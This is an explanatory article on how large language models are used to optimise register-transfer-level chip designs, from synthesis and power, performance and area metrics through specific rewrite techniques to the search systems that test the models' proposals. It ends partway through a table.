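# Language models for chip design: automated RTL optimisation and the reliability of its reported gains

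## What is RTL, and what does it mean to optimise it?

Register-transfer-level (RTL) code is the form in which engineers write most digital circuits. It lists the values a circuit stores and the calculations it performs on them in each tick of a clock. Software called a synthesis tool translates the code into logic gates, and other software then arranges the gates on a chip. Two pieces of RTL code can behave identically but produce circuits that differ in size, speed and power consumption, so engineers optimise RTL by rewriting working code to get a better circuit. Since 2024, researchers and chip companies have used large language models for some of this rewriting. They report reductions in circuit area from about one per cent to more than half, and part of that variation comes from differences in how they measure.

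### From code to silicon

A two-bit counter is small enough to follow all the way. It is the worked example in Yosys' *Mapping to cell libraries*, a chapter in the manual of an open-source synthesis tool. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, the heart of such a counter looks like this:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)        value <= 0;
  else if (enable)  value <= value + 1;
```

Each time the clock signal rises, the counter goes to zero if `reset` is on, adds one if `enable` is on, and otherwise keeps its value. After 3 it wraps to 0. The engineer has specified how many bits the circuit stores and how they change in each cycle, but not which gates to use. The engineer then simulates the code with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs.

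Synthesis comes next. Yosys first reduces the code to storage elements, an adder and some selection logic, then to generic gates such as AND, OR and XOR. Finally, it maps these onto a standard-cell library, the set of ready-made gates used to build the chip. The library in the example has only five cells: a flip-flop, which stores one bit (area 18 units), a NAND gate (4), a NOR gate (4), an inverter (3) and a buffer (6). It has no XOR gate, which addition needs, so Yosys has to build one from other cells, for instance from four NANDs with a total area of 16 units.

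Synthesis produces a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. A person working by hand can build the counter from two flip-flops and eleven NAND and NOR gates, for a total area of 2 × 18 + 11 × 4 = 80. A different arrangement, in which both bits share one NAND, replaces the eleven gates with eight NANDs, two NORs and an inverter, for a total area of 79. Synthesis tools make many thousands of such choices on a real design.

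A netlist still has no geometry. After synthesis, the flow of OpenROAD, an open-source program for physical design, begins with a floorplan, which fixes the chip's outline, the points where signals enter and leave, and the power grid. Placement then gives each cell a position. Next, the software builds the clock tree, adding buffers so that the clock signal reaches the flip-flops at nearly the same moment, and routing draws the wires. The software then extracts the wires' electrical properties, runs a last timing check and a check against the manufacturer's geometric rules, and writes the layout file, which is sent for manufacturing in a step called tape-out.

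As Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context*, cell positions and wire geometry set the resistance and capacitance of each connection, and therefore its delay. Any delay figure an engineer reads right after synthesis, before the wires are laid out, is therefore an estimate.

### Power, performance and area

Engineers judge the result on power, performance and area (PPA). Area, the simplest of these, is the sum of the areas of the cells, usually in square micrometres. Some researchers use the number of cells as a rough substitute.

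Power has a switching part and a leakage part. Whenever the output of a gate rises from 0 to 1, the supply has to charge the wire and the gate inputs attached to it. If their capacitance is C and the supply voltage is V, this takes an energy of C × V². Half of it turns to heat at once and the other half when the output falls again. Multiplying by the number of times this happens per second gives

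switching power = α × C × V² × f,

where f is the clock frequency and α, the activity factor, is the average number of such rises per clock cycle. In Harvey Mudd College's *Lecture 7*, α is 1 for the clock itself, ½ for a signal that changes once every cycle, and typically around 0.1 for logic. An output with a capacitance of 150 femtofarads at 1 volt and 1 GHz would then draw 15 microwatts.

Leakage is the current that flows through transistors that are nominally off, even when the circuit is idle. The same lecture gives an estimate of 6.1 watts of switching power and 0.86 watts of leakage for a chip with a billion transistors, built in an older 65-nanometre process and running at 1 GHz. Someone who edits RTL usually cannot change V or f, but they can change α, for example by stopping the clock to an idle register (clock gating), and C, by using fewer gates, which also reduces leakage. Since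 α depends on the data passing through the circuit, the accuracy of a power figure depends on the activity the engineer assumed.

Performance depends on how short the clock period can be. In each cycle, a signal leaves one register, passes through logic and must settle at the next register slightly before the clock rises again. That required margin is the receiving register's setup time. A path's slack is the time by which the signal must arrive minus the time at which it arrives. The path with the least slack is the critical path, and it limits the clock for the entire circuit.

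In an example from Hsia's (2026) lecture *Static Timing Analysis*, a clock with a 10 ns period takes 1 ns to reach each register. The signal leaves the first register 2 ns after the clock edge arrives there and spends up to 5 ns in the logic, so it reaches the second register at 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 ns at the latest. The next clock edge reaches the second register at 11 ns, and the setup time is 2 ns, so the signal must arrive by 9 ns. The path therefore has 1 ns of slack and meets its setup requirement.

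A path that needs 1.03 ns, including setup time, under a 1 ns clock has a slack of 1.00 − 1.03 = −0.03 ns. The circuit will not work reliably at 1 GHz, though it would at about 970 MHz. One of the test circuits in *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small address calculator, has this problem. The paper reports two timing figures for each circuit. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the largest shortfall, here −0.03 ns. Total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of the shortfalls over all the points where a signal arrives late, here −0.06 ns, so at least two signals must be late. A version that the benchmark's engineers improved by hand still misses the 1 ns target, with WNS and TNS both at −0.01 ns, but it is about 4% smaller and uses 6% less power.

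TNS is useful because WNS measures only the worst path, and a count of late paths doesn't measure how late they are. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026) reports two layouts of one design with 467 and 429 violations on the paths between registers. The counts are similar, but one layout has a WNS of −2.041 ns and a TNS of −54.4 ns, while the other has a WNS of −0.231 ns and a TNS of −18.8 ns.

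When every signal is on time, Lu and colleagues report a WNS of zero, whereas some other researchers report the remaining positive slack.

### One function, many circuits

The last line of the counter above could also read `else value <= value + enable;`. Since `enable` is either 0 or 1, the counter would behave the same in every cycle. A decent synthesis tool may well produce the same gates from both versions, since it removes many superficial differences. Other differences remain after synthesis because the versions calculate the result by different methods.

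Addition is the classic case. In the plainest adder each column waits for the carry from the column to its right, as in addition on paper, so delay grows with the width of the numbers. A carry-select adder computes the upper columns twice, once assuming that a carry will arrive and once assuming that it won't, and picks the right answer when the carry is known. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, tried this rewrite on one arithmetic region of a processor. The longest chain of elementary logic operations fell from 65 to 45. When they left the RTL alone and tuned the synthesis algorithm instead, it fell only to 61. (In a control region of the same processor the result went the other way: the RTL rewrite achieved nothing, and the change to synthesis cut the chain from 13 to 11.)

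Lu and colleagues give an even simpler example, a circuit that outputs 10 + 3 × `sel`, where `sel` is a four-bit number. The obvious code contains a multiplication and an addition, but `sel` has only sixteen possible values, so the code can list the sixteen answers instead. Under a very tight clock target of 0.1 ns, the list version used 49.7 µm² instead of 56.4 µm² and 0.39 mW instead of 0.44 mW, saving a little over a tenth of each. With a 1 ns clock and a stronger synthesis setting, the area saving shrank to about 3%.

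The carry-select adder also shows why improving one of the three measures can worsen the others. It is faster because it does some work twice, and the duplicate logic uses area and power. Single gates have the same trade-off. A larger gate drives its wires faster but is a heavier load for the gate before it. Transistors with a lower threshold voltage switch faster but leak more; in the Harvey Mudd lecture, typical leakage rises tenfold when the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.3 volts.

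Trade-offs like these appear throughout Lu and colleagues' results, even for code that experts improved by hand. The improved 16-bit comparator uses 13% less power than the original but 19% more area. The improved 64-bit arithmetic unit is 42% smaller under the 0.1 ns clock, but its WNS worsens from −0.51 to −0.74 ns.

When no version wins on everything, engineers compare designs by dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The designs that nothing else dominates form the Pareto front. Ping, Li and colleagues (2026), in *POET*, give figures for a small adder-subtractor and for rewrites of it by two language-model systems, their own POET and an earlier one called REvolution:

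| Version | Area (µm²) | Critical path (ns) | Power (µW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 201.89 | 0.58 | 161.0 |
| REvolution | 135.93 | 0.64 | 114.0 |
| POET | 153.75 | 0.55 | 99.2 |

POET's version dominates the original. REvolution's does not, because it is slower, but it is the smallest of the three, so an engineer with time to spare on this path and no spare room on the chip might prefer it. Neither rewrite dominates the other, so which one is better depends on which measure matters more.

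### Optimising code and generating it

RTL optimisation means changing the code to improve the circuit while keeping the required behaviour the same. *ROVER* (Coward, Drane and Constantinides, 2024) formally defines the task as finding, for a given implementation R, an equivalent R′ that minimises some metric, typically area or delay. Two implementations are equivalent if they produce identical outputs for all inputs. Ping and colleagues use the same equivalence condition but minimise power, area and delay together, so their result is a Pareto front.

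For circuits with registers, the engineer has to decide what counts as "the same behaviour" before anyone can check a rewrite. For example, a standard fix for a path that is too slow for the clock is pipelining, which adds a register in the middle. Each half is then short enough for the clock, but the result comes out one cycle later. Whether that counts as the same behaviour depends on whether the rest of the chip can tolerate the delay.

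Generating RTL differs from optimising it in that the model has to produce a working circuit from a description in ordinary language ("a two-bit counter with reset and enable"). *COEVO* (2026) sorts earlier systems by whether they start from a specification or need a correct implementation to begin with, though some systems generate code from a specification and tune its PPA as they go. The starting point affects what can be measured, because an existing circuit determines what the outputs should be and provides a baseline for any claimed saving. But an inefficient baseline makes almost any rewrite look good.

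Automatic RTL rewriting predates language models. ROVER uses a fixed set of rules, inspired by the practice of designers at Intel, that each replace an arithmetic expression with an equal one. The order in which rules are applied matters. Take (x × 2) shifted right by one place, in a setting where nothing overflows. Rewriting x × 2 as a left shift lets the two shifts cancel, leaving x. Rewriting it as x + x doesn't allow this cancellation, and a tool that had overwritten the original expression could not go back. ROVER keeps all the equivalent versions side by side in a data structure called an e-graph, so it can still use the earlier ones. This also lets it apply rewrites that make a circuit temporarily larger. Coward and colleagues report area reductions of up to 63% and support each result with a chain of equivalence checks. However, ROVER handles only arithmetic logic between registers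 and finds only the improvements its rules can produce.

Synthesis tools have a related limit, which is that they optimise within the structure that the RTL expresses and do not change it (*Meta-RTL*, 2026). A language model can propose a change for which nobody has written a rule. It can use the names, comments and overall shape of the code to infer what a block is for, and then suggest another way to implement it. *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that restructures floating-point logic, removes redundant paths and selects a different micro-architecture (a different internal organisation for the same function). A language model can also work on state machines and other control logic, which ROVER's rules do not cover.

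A circuit rewritten by a language model is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the original. Of the models that Lu and colleagues tested on their 36 circuits, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that is weak by current standards, optimised the most aggressively. In the run they describe in most detail, it improved 15 of the circuits but produced code that worked correctly for only 22.

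## Which rewrites still help after synthesis has done its own work?

A synthesis tool also changes a circuit's logic, so an edit to the RTL helps only if the tool would not have reached the same result without it. Fewer edits make a difference when the tool is stronger.

### What the tool does on its own

Design Compiler, a commercial synthesis tool, starts with the arithmetic and works down to individual gates, according to Synopsys' *Design Compiler Optimization Reference Manual* (2009). It calculates a repeated expression only once and lets two operations that never run at the same time share one adder. It works out the consequences of fixed values (constant propagation), removes registers that never change, and merges registers that always hold equal or opposite values. It then restructures the Boolean logic, chooses cells from the library (technology mapping), and makes further changes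 to meet the delay and area targets. Yosys has a simpler routine, described in YosysHQ's *Optimization passes*. It folds constants, merges duplicate cells, simplifies the selection logic, and removes whatever is unused, repeating these steps until the circuit stops changing.

Commercial tools also have special methods for sums. To calculate a + b + c + d, a tool can build a compressor tree, which reduces the four numbers to two without passing carries from column to column, and then add those two with an ordinary adder. In *Automatic Datapath Optimization using E-Graphs*, a forerunner of their ROVER work, Coward, Constantinides and Drane (2022) note that tools do this well for consecutive additions but often fail to do it when other logic sits between them.

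An edit is pointless if it repeats work the synthesis tool already does, such as writing `x << 1` for `x * 2`, giving a repeated expression its own name, or deleting an unused signal. Which edits are redundant depends on the tool and its age. The *Guide to HDL Coding Styles for Synthesis* (2000) describes a Synopsys tool that builds one shared adder for `if (cond) z = a+b; else z = c+d;` but two for the equivalent `z = cond ? a+b : c+d;`, so rewriting the second form as the first saved an adder.

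Renaming variables and reordering blocks can change a circuit's reported area. Coward and colleagues made 30 copies of each of three versions of a digital filter, varying only these details. With 12-bit inputs, one version produced smaller circuits on average, but the smallest circuit came from a copy of another version. A small saving from a single synthesis run may therefore be due to chance.

### Two edits, one of them useless

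Lu and colleagues contrast two pairs of circuits. The first comes from the test set of RTLRewriter, a language-model system from 2024. All its signals are eight bits wide:

```
// original            // edited
s1 = a + b;            s1 = a + b;
t1 = s1 + 0;           s2 = s1 * 2;
t2 = s1 * 1;
s2 = t1 + t2;
```

Adding 0 and multiplying by 1 change nothing, so `t1` and `t2` both equal `s1`, and `s2` is `s1 + s1`. Doubling a binary number moves every bit one place to the left, which takes wires but no gates. Both versions therefore need only one adder. Design Compiler made these simplifications and produced identical results for both versions: 106 cells, an area of 94.7 µm², 0.51 mW, and the same timing. A tool that did not recognise the doubling would build a second adder for the original, and the edit would look like a large saving. This pair is not unusual. Under Design Compiler's stronger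 setting and a 1 ns clock, only 13 of the 43 published pairs that Lu and colleagues re-tested clearly improved.

The second pair is the 10 + 3 × `sel` circuit described earlier, which Lu and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark:

```
// original
dout_next = 10 + sel*3;      // a register then stores dout_next

// edited
case (sel)
  0:       dout <= 10;
  1:       dout <= 13;
  ...
  14:      dout <= 52;
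  default: dout <= 55;
endcase
```

In this case, the table version was still better after synthesis with Design Compiler. It uses 12% less area and has 31 cells instead of 38, and its worst negative slack improves from −0.11 to −0.08 ns.

The likely reason is that the tool builds arithmetic blocks for `*` and `+` and then trims them. With the table, it can directly minimise seven output bits, each a function of four input bits. This works because `sel` is narrow. A 16-bit input would need a table of 65,536 entries, and the multiplier would almost certainly be smaller.

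### Rewriting the arithmetic

Lu and colleagues name six kinds of edit that still help under strong synthesis: narrower bit widths, precomputed tables, simpler operators, shared resources, simpler control and better state encoding. Power-saving edits to clocks and operands form another group, which Ping and colleagues' POET also uses.

Narrowing an oversized register can still help after synthesis. Suppose an engineer declares a counter that runs from 0 to 9 as `reg [31:0] n` when `reg [3:0] n` would do. The upper 28 bits stay at zero, but to detect this, the tool would have to follow the counter from reset through every value it can reach. Ordinary logic optimisation works on the gates between registers and assumes that a register may hold any value.

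Sometimes the better width is the larger one. Synopsys' *Techniques for Improving QoR Using analyze_datapath_extraction* (2014) has an example in which all four inputs are eight bits wide:

```
wire [15:0] t;         // better: wire [16:0] t;
assign t = a*b + c;
assign z = t + d;      // z has 17 bits
```

The tool treats a 16-bit product plus another number as possibly needing 17 bits. If `t` has 16 bits, the tool must account for the possible loss of the top bit, so it keeps the first sum separate from the second. If `t` has 17 bits, it merges the multiplication and both additions into one block, which is smaller and faster. A person who considers values instead of widths can see that the two versions are equivalent. The top bit is never needed, because 255 × 255 + 255 = 65,280 fits in 16 bits.

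The same edit can also break a circuit. In an example from Coward and colleagues, a circuit stores the sum of two 8-bit numbers, A and B, in an 8-bit signal and then adds C. If A is 200 and B is 100, the signal holds 44, not 300. Widening the signal, or regrouping the sum as A + (B + C), changes the result. ROVER therefore attaches a condition on widths and signs to most of its rules.

Cheaper operators help less often than one might expect, since synthesis tools already replace a multiplication by a constant with shifts and additions. They miss the sharing between several such multiplications. To produce 3x, 7x and 21x, three additions or subtractions are enough:

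```
x3  = (x << 1) + x;
x7  = (x << 3) - x;
x21 = (x7 << 1) + x7;
```

In Coward and colleagues' 2022 test of this problem, the shared version was 22% faster when both circuits had the same small area. At the tightest clock that both could meet, it was 15% larger, because `x21` can't be computed until `x7` is ready.

A more reliable approach is to move logic that prevents the synthesis tool from applying optimisations it already has. In `((a*b) << s) + c`, the shift separates the multiplication from the addition. Rewriting this as `(a << s)*b + c`, with wide enough signals, makes the two operations adjacent, so the tool merges them. This reduced the area by 32% at the shortest clock period both versions could meet.

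Their largest saving came from rewriting expressions of the form a × b + c × (~b), where ~b is b with every bit flipped, in an image-smoothing circuit supplied by Intel. A multiplier adds up one row for each bit of b. Exactly one of b and ~b has a 1 in each position, so each row needs only a or c, and one set of rows can serve both products. Design Compiler can apply this optimisation, but only if it detects the pattern. An Intel engineer had spent a week on the circuit by hand, and the program matched the result in 140 seconds. At the fastest speed the original could reach, the rewrite cut the area by 71%, from 550 to 158 µm². That figure overstates the benefit, because a circuit running at its speed limit needs larger gates. With each version at its own limit, the new one was 28% smaller and 13% faster.

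Resource sharing replaces two units with one and selects its inputs:

```
z = sel ? a*b : c*d;                     // two multipliers
z = (sel ? a : c) * (sel ? b : d);       // one multiplier
```

Modern synthesis tools can make two operations share one hardware unit in simple cases. They have more trouble when the operations happen in different cycles or modules, because the tool then has to prove that both are never needed at once. An engineer may know this from the specification and can write the sharing into the RTL. The selection logic in front of the shared unit adds delay, so this rewrite suits paths with timing slack.

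### Simplifying control

A state machine is a circuit that moves between a fixed set of named states, such as "idle", "reading" and "done". Two states are redundant if they give the same outputs and, for every input, lead to the same or equivalent next states. For example, code written over several years may have states `WAIT_A` and `WAIT_B` that both do nothing until `go` arrives and then enter `RUN`, so one of them can be removed.

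In *SymRTLO* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an exact state-reduction algorithm cut a state machine from 11 states to 4, its area from 833 to 404 µm² and its power from 2.25 to 1.17 mW. Given a description of the algorithm, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that is weak by current standards, removed only one state, and the area rose to 993 µm². The SymRTLO system instead has the language model write a program that carries out the reduction, which is a sensible approach for a task with an exact solution.

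State encoding assigns a bit pattern to each state. Four states fit in two flip-flops as 00, 01, 10 and 11. One-hot encoding uses four flip-flops with exactly one on at a time, so a single bit is enough to identify a state. Gray encoding orders the patterns so that successive states differ in one bit, which reduces switching.

Design Compiler can optimise state machines, including their encoding, if the code describes them in a form it recognises. But the best encoding for power depends on how often the finished chip will take each transition, which the tool can't determine from the code. In Lu and colleagues' encoding example, the hand-improved version is 21% smaller and uses 14% less power under strong synthesis. Ping and colleagues optimised the circuit of the same name for power, using Yosys and a different starting version, and cut power by 80% but increased area by 15%.

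### Stopping what need not switch

A register uses power on every clock tick, even when its value stays the same, unless clock gating intervenes. Synthesis tools insert the gating cell themselves, but only where the code shows when the register can hold its value. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOGATE*, give the basic rewrite:

```
q <= d;                // clocked every cycle
if (en) q <= d;        // the tool can stop the clock when en is 0
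```

The hard part is finding `en`. It can be 0 only when `d` already equals `q` or nothing depends on `q`. Whether either condition holds depends on the whole circuit and sometimes on the protocol it follows.

*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (Chang, Kim and Shin, 2026) divides the work among four language-model agents. The first adds an enable condition where one is missing, and the second makes existing conditions stricter. The third splits registers so that their parts can be gated separately. For example, the upper four bits of an 8-bit counter change only when the lower four are 1111, so with their own gate they need the clock in only one cycle out of 16.

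The fourth agent changes the calculation. A shift-and-add multiplier normally shifts the multiplicand one place at each step and stores the result. The agent's version stores the multiplicand once, at the start, and shifts it by the required distance when adding it, so the multiplicand register needs a clock signal only when a new multiplication begins.

On five designs, these rewrites cut power by 23.6% on average, against 4.1% for a commercial tool that looks for registers with unchanging inputs or unused outputs. The average covers idle, typical and peak workloads. Idle circuits offer the most to save, and the average under peak workloads alone is 16%. The savings depend even more on how many flip-flops are already gated. Power fell by 23% to 59%, depending on the workload, in an encryption circuit where the tool had gated only a quarter of them, but by only 3% to 6% in a processor core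 where 97% were already gated.

Gating can increase area and reduce timing slack. Wang, Deng and colleagues used it to cut the switching power of a 32-bit counter by 55%, but the rewrite added 1.6% to the area and used up all 0.45 ns of the slack. Edits tuned to a single workload can also raise power on others. On one of NVIDIA's production designs, such edits saved power on nine of 13 workloads but raised it by up to 10.7% on the other four.

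Operand isolation applies the same idea to logic between registers. In `y = use_mul ? a*b : c`, the multiplier keeps switching whenever `a` or `b` changes, even if the circuit ignores its answer. The rewrite feeds it zeros when it is idle:

```
am = use_mul ? a : 0;
bm = use_mul ? b : 0;
y  = use_mul ? am*bm : c;
```

The first two lines are logically redundant, so adding them does not help a tool minimise area. They also lie on the path into the multiplier. In Ping and colleagues' run on a 64-bit arithmetic unit, the design had 6.7% less power and 35.7% less delay than the original after resource sharing. Operand isolation then increased the power saving to 9.2% but reduced the delay saving to 26.5%.

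### Changing what happens in each cycle

All the edits so far preserve cycle behaviour, meaning that the same inputs give the same outputs in every clock cycle. Synthesis works under that restriction too. Pipelining and most microarchitectural changes alter cycle behaviour, so they can produce circuits that no synthesis setting will.

Take a circuit that calculates a × b + c in one cycle, and a pipelined version of it:

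```
y <= a*b + c;          // result after one cycle

p  <= a*b;             // result after two cycles
c1 <= c;
y  <= p + c1;
```

The register `c1` delays `c` by a cycle so that it is added to the right product. Leaving it out is an easy mistake. If the multiplication takes 0.8 ns, the addition takes 0.4 ns and the registers add no delay, the original needs a clock period of 1.2 ns. The pipelined version needs 0.8 ns and delivers 50% more results per second, but each result takes 1.6 ns to appear and the circuit has more registers.

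Synthesis tools can also retime a design, moving existing registers to better positions without changing the number of cycles. In its 2014 article, Synopsys advises engineers to put pipeline registers at the output and let the tool move them, rather than placing them between multiplications by hand, because the tool can't merge arithmetic across a register. In the article's example, this change and corrections to widths and signs together removed all 81 timing violations and cut the area by 24%, and the result still takes two cycles. Synopsys wrote the example to break its own guidelines, so real code will usually gain less.

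A 32-bit divider in Lu and colleagues' benchmark shows the limit of edits that preserve cycle behaviour. The hand-improved version has less than half the area of the original, 6,703 µm² instead of 14,296 µm². But it misses a 1 ns clock by 10.19 ns, hardly better than the original's 10.69 ns. A different microarchitecture could reuse one subtractor 32 times, producing one bit of the quotient per cycle. It would be far smaller and could run on a much faster clock, but each division would take about 32 cycles.

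A small divider that produces one result every 32 cycles is clearly better if the chip divides once in a thousand cycles. If the chip needs a new result every cycle, it would take 32 of these dividers to keep up, and most of the area saving would disappear. These cases can't be told apart from a table of area and clock speed, so a fair comparison also has to give the delay of each result in cycles (latency) and the number of results per second (throughput). It should also compare energy per result rather than power, because a circuit on a faster clock can draw more power even if it uses less energy for each calculation. The change may also add circuitry outside the measured module, for example when neighbouring blocks need extra registers to hold data while they wait for a later result.

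Pipelining also conflicts with some other edits, such as resource sharing. A full pipeline keeps every unit busy in every cycle, so two operations cannot take turns using the same unit. Wang, Ye and colleagues list the two as opposing choices for this kind of reason. Language models also sometimes pipeline circuits that do not allow it. Lu and colleagues inspected 40 rewrites that had valid syntax but behaved incorrectly, and found that over-aggressive pipelining was one of the three main causes, including in state machines that needed a result by a particular cycle.

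## How do language-model systems look for a better version of a circuit?

A language model can suggest any of the rewrites described so far, but some break the circuit and many others make no difference after synthesis. Optimisation systems therefore run the model in a loop that tests each suggestion with ordinary chip-design software. These systems differ mainly in how they choose the next version to work on, what knowledge they give the model, and whether the model changes during the search.

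### The common loop

1. The language model receives the current code and a goal, such as lower power, and writes a new version.
2. A compiler rejects the version if it has syntax errors.
3. A simulator or an equivalence checker tests whether it still behaves like the original.
4. A synthesis tool turns it into gates.
5. The system reads the area, delay and power from the tool's reports.
6. It keeps or discards the version, depending on how these figures compare with those of earlier versions.
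7. It picks a version it has kept, gives it to the model along with the results, and starts again, until the budget runs out.

The quick tests run first, so broken code doesn't use up a synthesis run. If an attempt fails in POET, the model receives the error log and has up to three chances to repair the code. In *RTLScout*, the model receives the number of failed checks (4,185 out of 18,874,371 in one example). If the code works, the model receives the slowest signal path, which shows where the circuit could be made faster.

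### Comparing versions that trade one measure for another

Step 6 is easy when one version is better on every measure, but often none is. Suppose a system has produced three working versions of a circuit, all with the same area as the original. Power and delay are percentages of the original's:

| Version | Power | Delay | Average | Product, as a fraction of the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
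| A | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0.60 |
| B | 82 | 82 | 82 | 0.67 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 80 | 0.60 |

A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. REvolution, the earlier system in the adder-subtractor comparison above, ranks versions this way. With equal weights, A and C tie and B comes last. With 70% of the weight on power, A scores 72, B 82 and C 88. No choice of weights ranks B first, yet B is the only version that improves both measures, and the only one that would suit an engineer who needs to reduce each by at least 10%.

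*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies area, delay and power together. This "PPA product" has no weights to choose, but it still fixes how the three trade off, since halving the power exactly makes up for doubling the delay. The product also ranks B last.

Pareto ranking keeps all three, because none dominates another. A fourth version with a power of 85 and a delay of 90 would drop to a second level, since B beats it on both. *PRISM* (2026) argues that a search should produce a set like this rather than a single winner, because PPA has several objectives. However, the ranking does not determine which of A, B and C to develop further, so the search needs a second rule. POET sorts them by power, lowest first, which gives the order A, B, C.

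### Searching with feedback from the tools

*RTLRewriter* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first system to use a language model to optimise RTL. It ran on GPT-4V, which is weak by current standards, but later systems still use its test circuits and many of its ideas.

RTLRewriter first splits a large design into parts, because the model rewrote small parts better and the parts can be synthesised in parallel. For each part, it then retrieves circuit diagrams, code samples, written advice and algorithms from a database. Yao and colleagues found that giving the model all of this material sometimes made the results worse, so they made the search for a better version also select what to include.

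The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its attempts on branches that have done well so far. It begins with seven branches, one for each combination of retrieved material. At each step the model can rewrite the code, analyse what to optimise, continue an earlier optimisation or check its own work. A rewrite scores 0 if it fails verification, 0.5 if it works but is no better than the original, and 1 if it is better. To choose a branch, the system adds three terms: the branch's average score, a term for expected cost, and an exploration bonus of

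√(2 ln T / N),

where T is the total number of attempts and N the number on that branch. After 20 attempts, a branch tried twice has a bonus of 1.73 and a branch tried ten times has 0.77, so the search returns to neglected branches now and then. The scoring is coarse, because a saving of 1% and a saving of 50% both count as 1.

On 14 small circuits synthesised with Yosys, RTLRewriter reduced the number of wires by 31% and the number of cells by 23% (geometric means). GPT-4 alone achieved 15% and 13%. On five longer designs, including a processor and a neural network, RTLRewriter cut area by 19% and delay by 4%. But an e-graph optimiser that Yao and colleagues added to Yosys had already cut area by about 12% and delay by 2% without a language model.

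POET, by Ping and colleagues, replaces the tree with a population of ten versions that evolves over ten generations. In each generation it creates ten new versions, giving the model one of six instructions for each: improve the weakest measure, restructure the code, try a very different architecture, simplify, add a complementary technique, or combine two parents. It chooses the instruction with a formula like the one above and counts a success whenever the new version uses less power than the original.

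The system then fills the ten places in the next generation from the old and new versions. It sorts them into Pareto levels and ranks the versions within each level by power. With L levels, level k receives a share of the places proportional to L − k + 1, rounded down, with a minimum of one. Three levels would receive five, three and one places. The lower levels keep some places because a version that is mediocre now may contain an idea that proves useful later. *Meta-RTL* gives a similar reason for not always promoting the best-scoring version, which is that successful restructuring often makes a design look worse at first.

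Ping and colleagues tested POET on Lu and colleagues' benchmark, using GPT-4o-mini, Yosys and a 45-nanometre library. The benchmark has two versions of each circuit, and they started from the one that used more power. POET had the lowest power on all 40 circuits, the smallest area on 29 and the shortest delay on 27. However, it tied with another method on power for 17 circuits, usually with REvolution, and on one multiplexer no method changed anything. The other methods had the same number of model calls, so POET's 23 outright wins on power are reasonable evidence for its search method.

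The number of circuits with the best power fell from 40 to 10 when random selection replaced the evolutionary selection of survivors, to 30 without the power-first ranking, and to 31 without the circuit-design techniques in the prompts. Removing the ranking also raised the counts for area and delay slightly, to 31 and 30, so the ranking steers the search towards power and slightly away from area and delay.

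RTLScout has four phases and gives the model more freedom within each run. In the first phase, the model works as an agent that edits files, calls an evaluation tool and reads the results, for up to 30 steps. After each run, a separate model call summarises what worked and what failed, and later runs receive the summary. Some later runs also start from one of the best designs so far. In the second phase, the agent also marks parts of the circuit for a gate-level optimiser. In the third, a program with no language model tries 180 combinations of adder structures, multiplier structures and timing targets on each of the best designs. The fourth phase applies long, randomised gate-level optimisation to the results.

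The main test circuit was a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, synthesised with Yosys and a research library that imitates a 7-nanometre process. The agent ran on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

| Method | Smallest area (µm²) | Shortest delay (ps) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 116 | 1,530 |
| Adder and multiplier library only | 109 | 1,339 |
| Agent, then library | 98 | 1,083 |
| Gate-level optimiser only | 89 | 1,000 |
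| Phases 1 to 3 | 81 | 949 |
| All four phases | 77 | 949 |

The full pipeline reduces area by 34% and delay by 38%, though the two reductions may come from different versions of the circuit. The gate-level optimiser alone achieves 23% and 35%, so most of the gain on this circuit doesn't require a language model. The agent matters more on a dot-product unit about six times as large. There, the optimiser alone cuts area by 8% but slightly increases delay, while the agent's rewrites alone cut delay by 36%.

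The results also depended on the optimisation goal. Before the third phase, runs optimised for area reached 84 µm², and runs optimised for speed reached a delay of 1,134 ps. Each found designs the other missed, so *RTLScout* recommends running both and pooling the results.

The same agent also worked on RTLRewriter's 14 small circuits. Its Verilog versions had on average 10.9% fewer cells than the optimised versions that Yao and colleagues published. The reduction rose to 25.8% when the agent wrote in Spire, a Python-based hardware language made for the project. Without the marks that call the optimisers, the agent did about equally well in both languages, so Spire's advantage seems to come from the optimisers.

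Dr. RTL, which Fang and colleagues published in April 2026, also uses synthesis feedback to guide repeated rewrites. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with RTLScout on 16 designs averaging 1,000 lines of code, giving both systems the same language model and ten rounds. Every design started with a clock too fast for it. RTLScout improved worst negative slack (WNS) by 55% on average and Dr. RTL by 52%, while Dr. RTL improved total negative slack (TNS) by 51% and RTLScout by 45%. Both made the circuits slightly larger. RTLScout's lead on WNS comes from a single controller, whose slack it raised from −8.9 to +17 ns. Without that circuit, Dr. RTL would lead on WNS by about 55% to 40%.

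In all these systems, people designed the search procedure. *Meta-RTL* automates that design too. It starts with a minimal search loop and has a language model revise it. The design tools, the budget per circuit and the model that rewrites the circuits stay the same.

### Giving the model rules

Feedback shows whether a rewrite worked, but the model still has to generate one first. Several systems therefore give the model known optimisations, or have it write programs that apply them exactly.

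To build SymRTLO, Wang, Ye and colleagues used a language model to turn lecture notes, manuals and example designs into a library of rules, each labelled with its goal. Given a circuit, the system retrieves the rules that best match the code and the user's goal. The labels help it avoid combining conflicting rules.

Many of the rules are templates that operate on the syntax tree, a representation of the code in which each operation is a node and its inputs are branches. Each template has a condition, which selects nodes, and a transformation, which replaces them. For example, a template might replace every addition of zero with the other input. A program applies the change, so the model can't introduce an error partway through. The model writes each template once, and the system adds it to the library if it passes testing. The model then only has to choose which templates to use and in what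 order. The minimisation scripts described earlier handle state machines separately.

Wang, Ye and colleagues give results with and without Design Compiler's own optimisations. The difference is large for the five circuits that contain algorithms rather than simple state machines:

| Circuit | Area saving without tool optimisation | Area saving with it |
|---|---|---|
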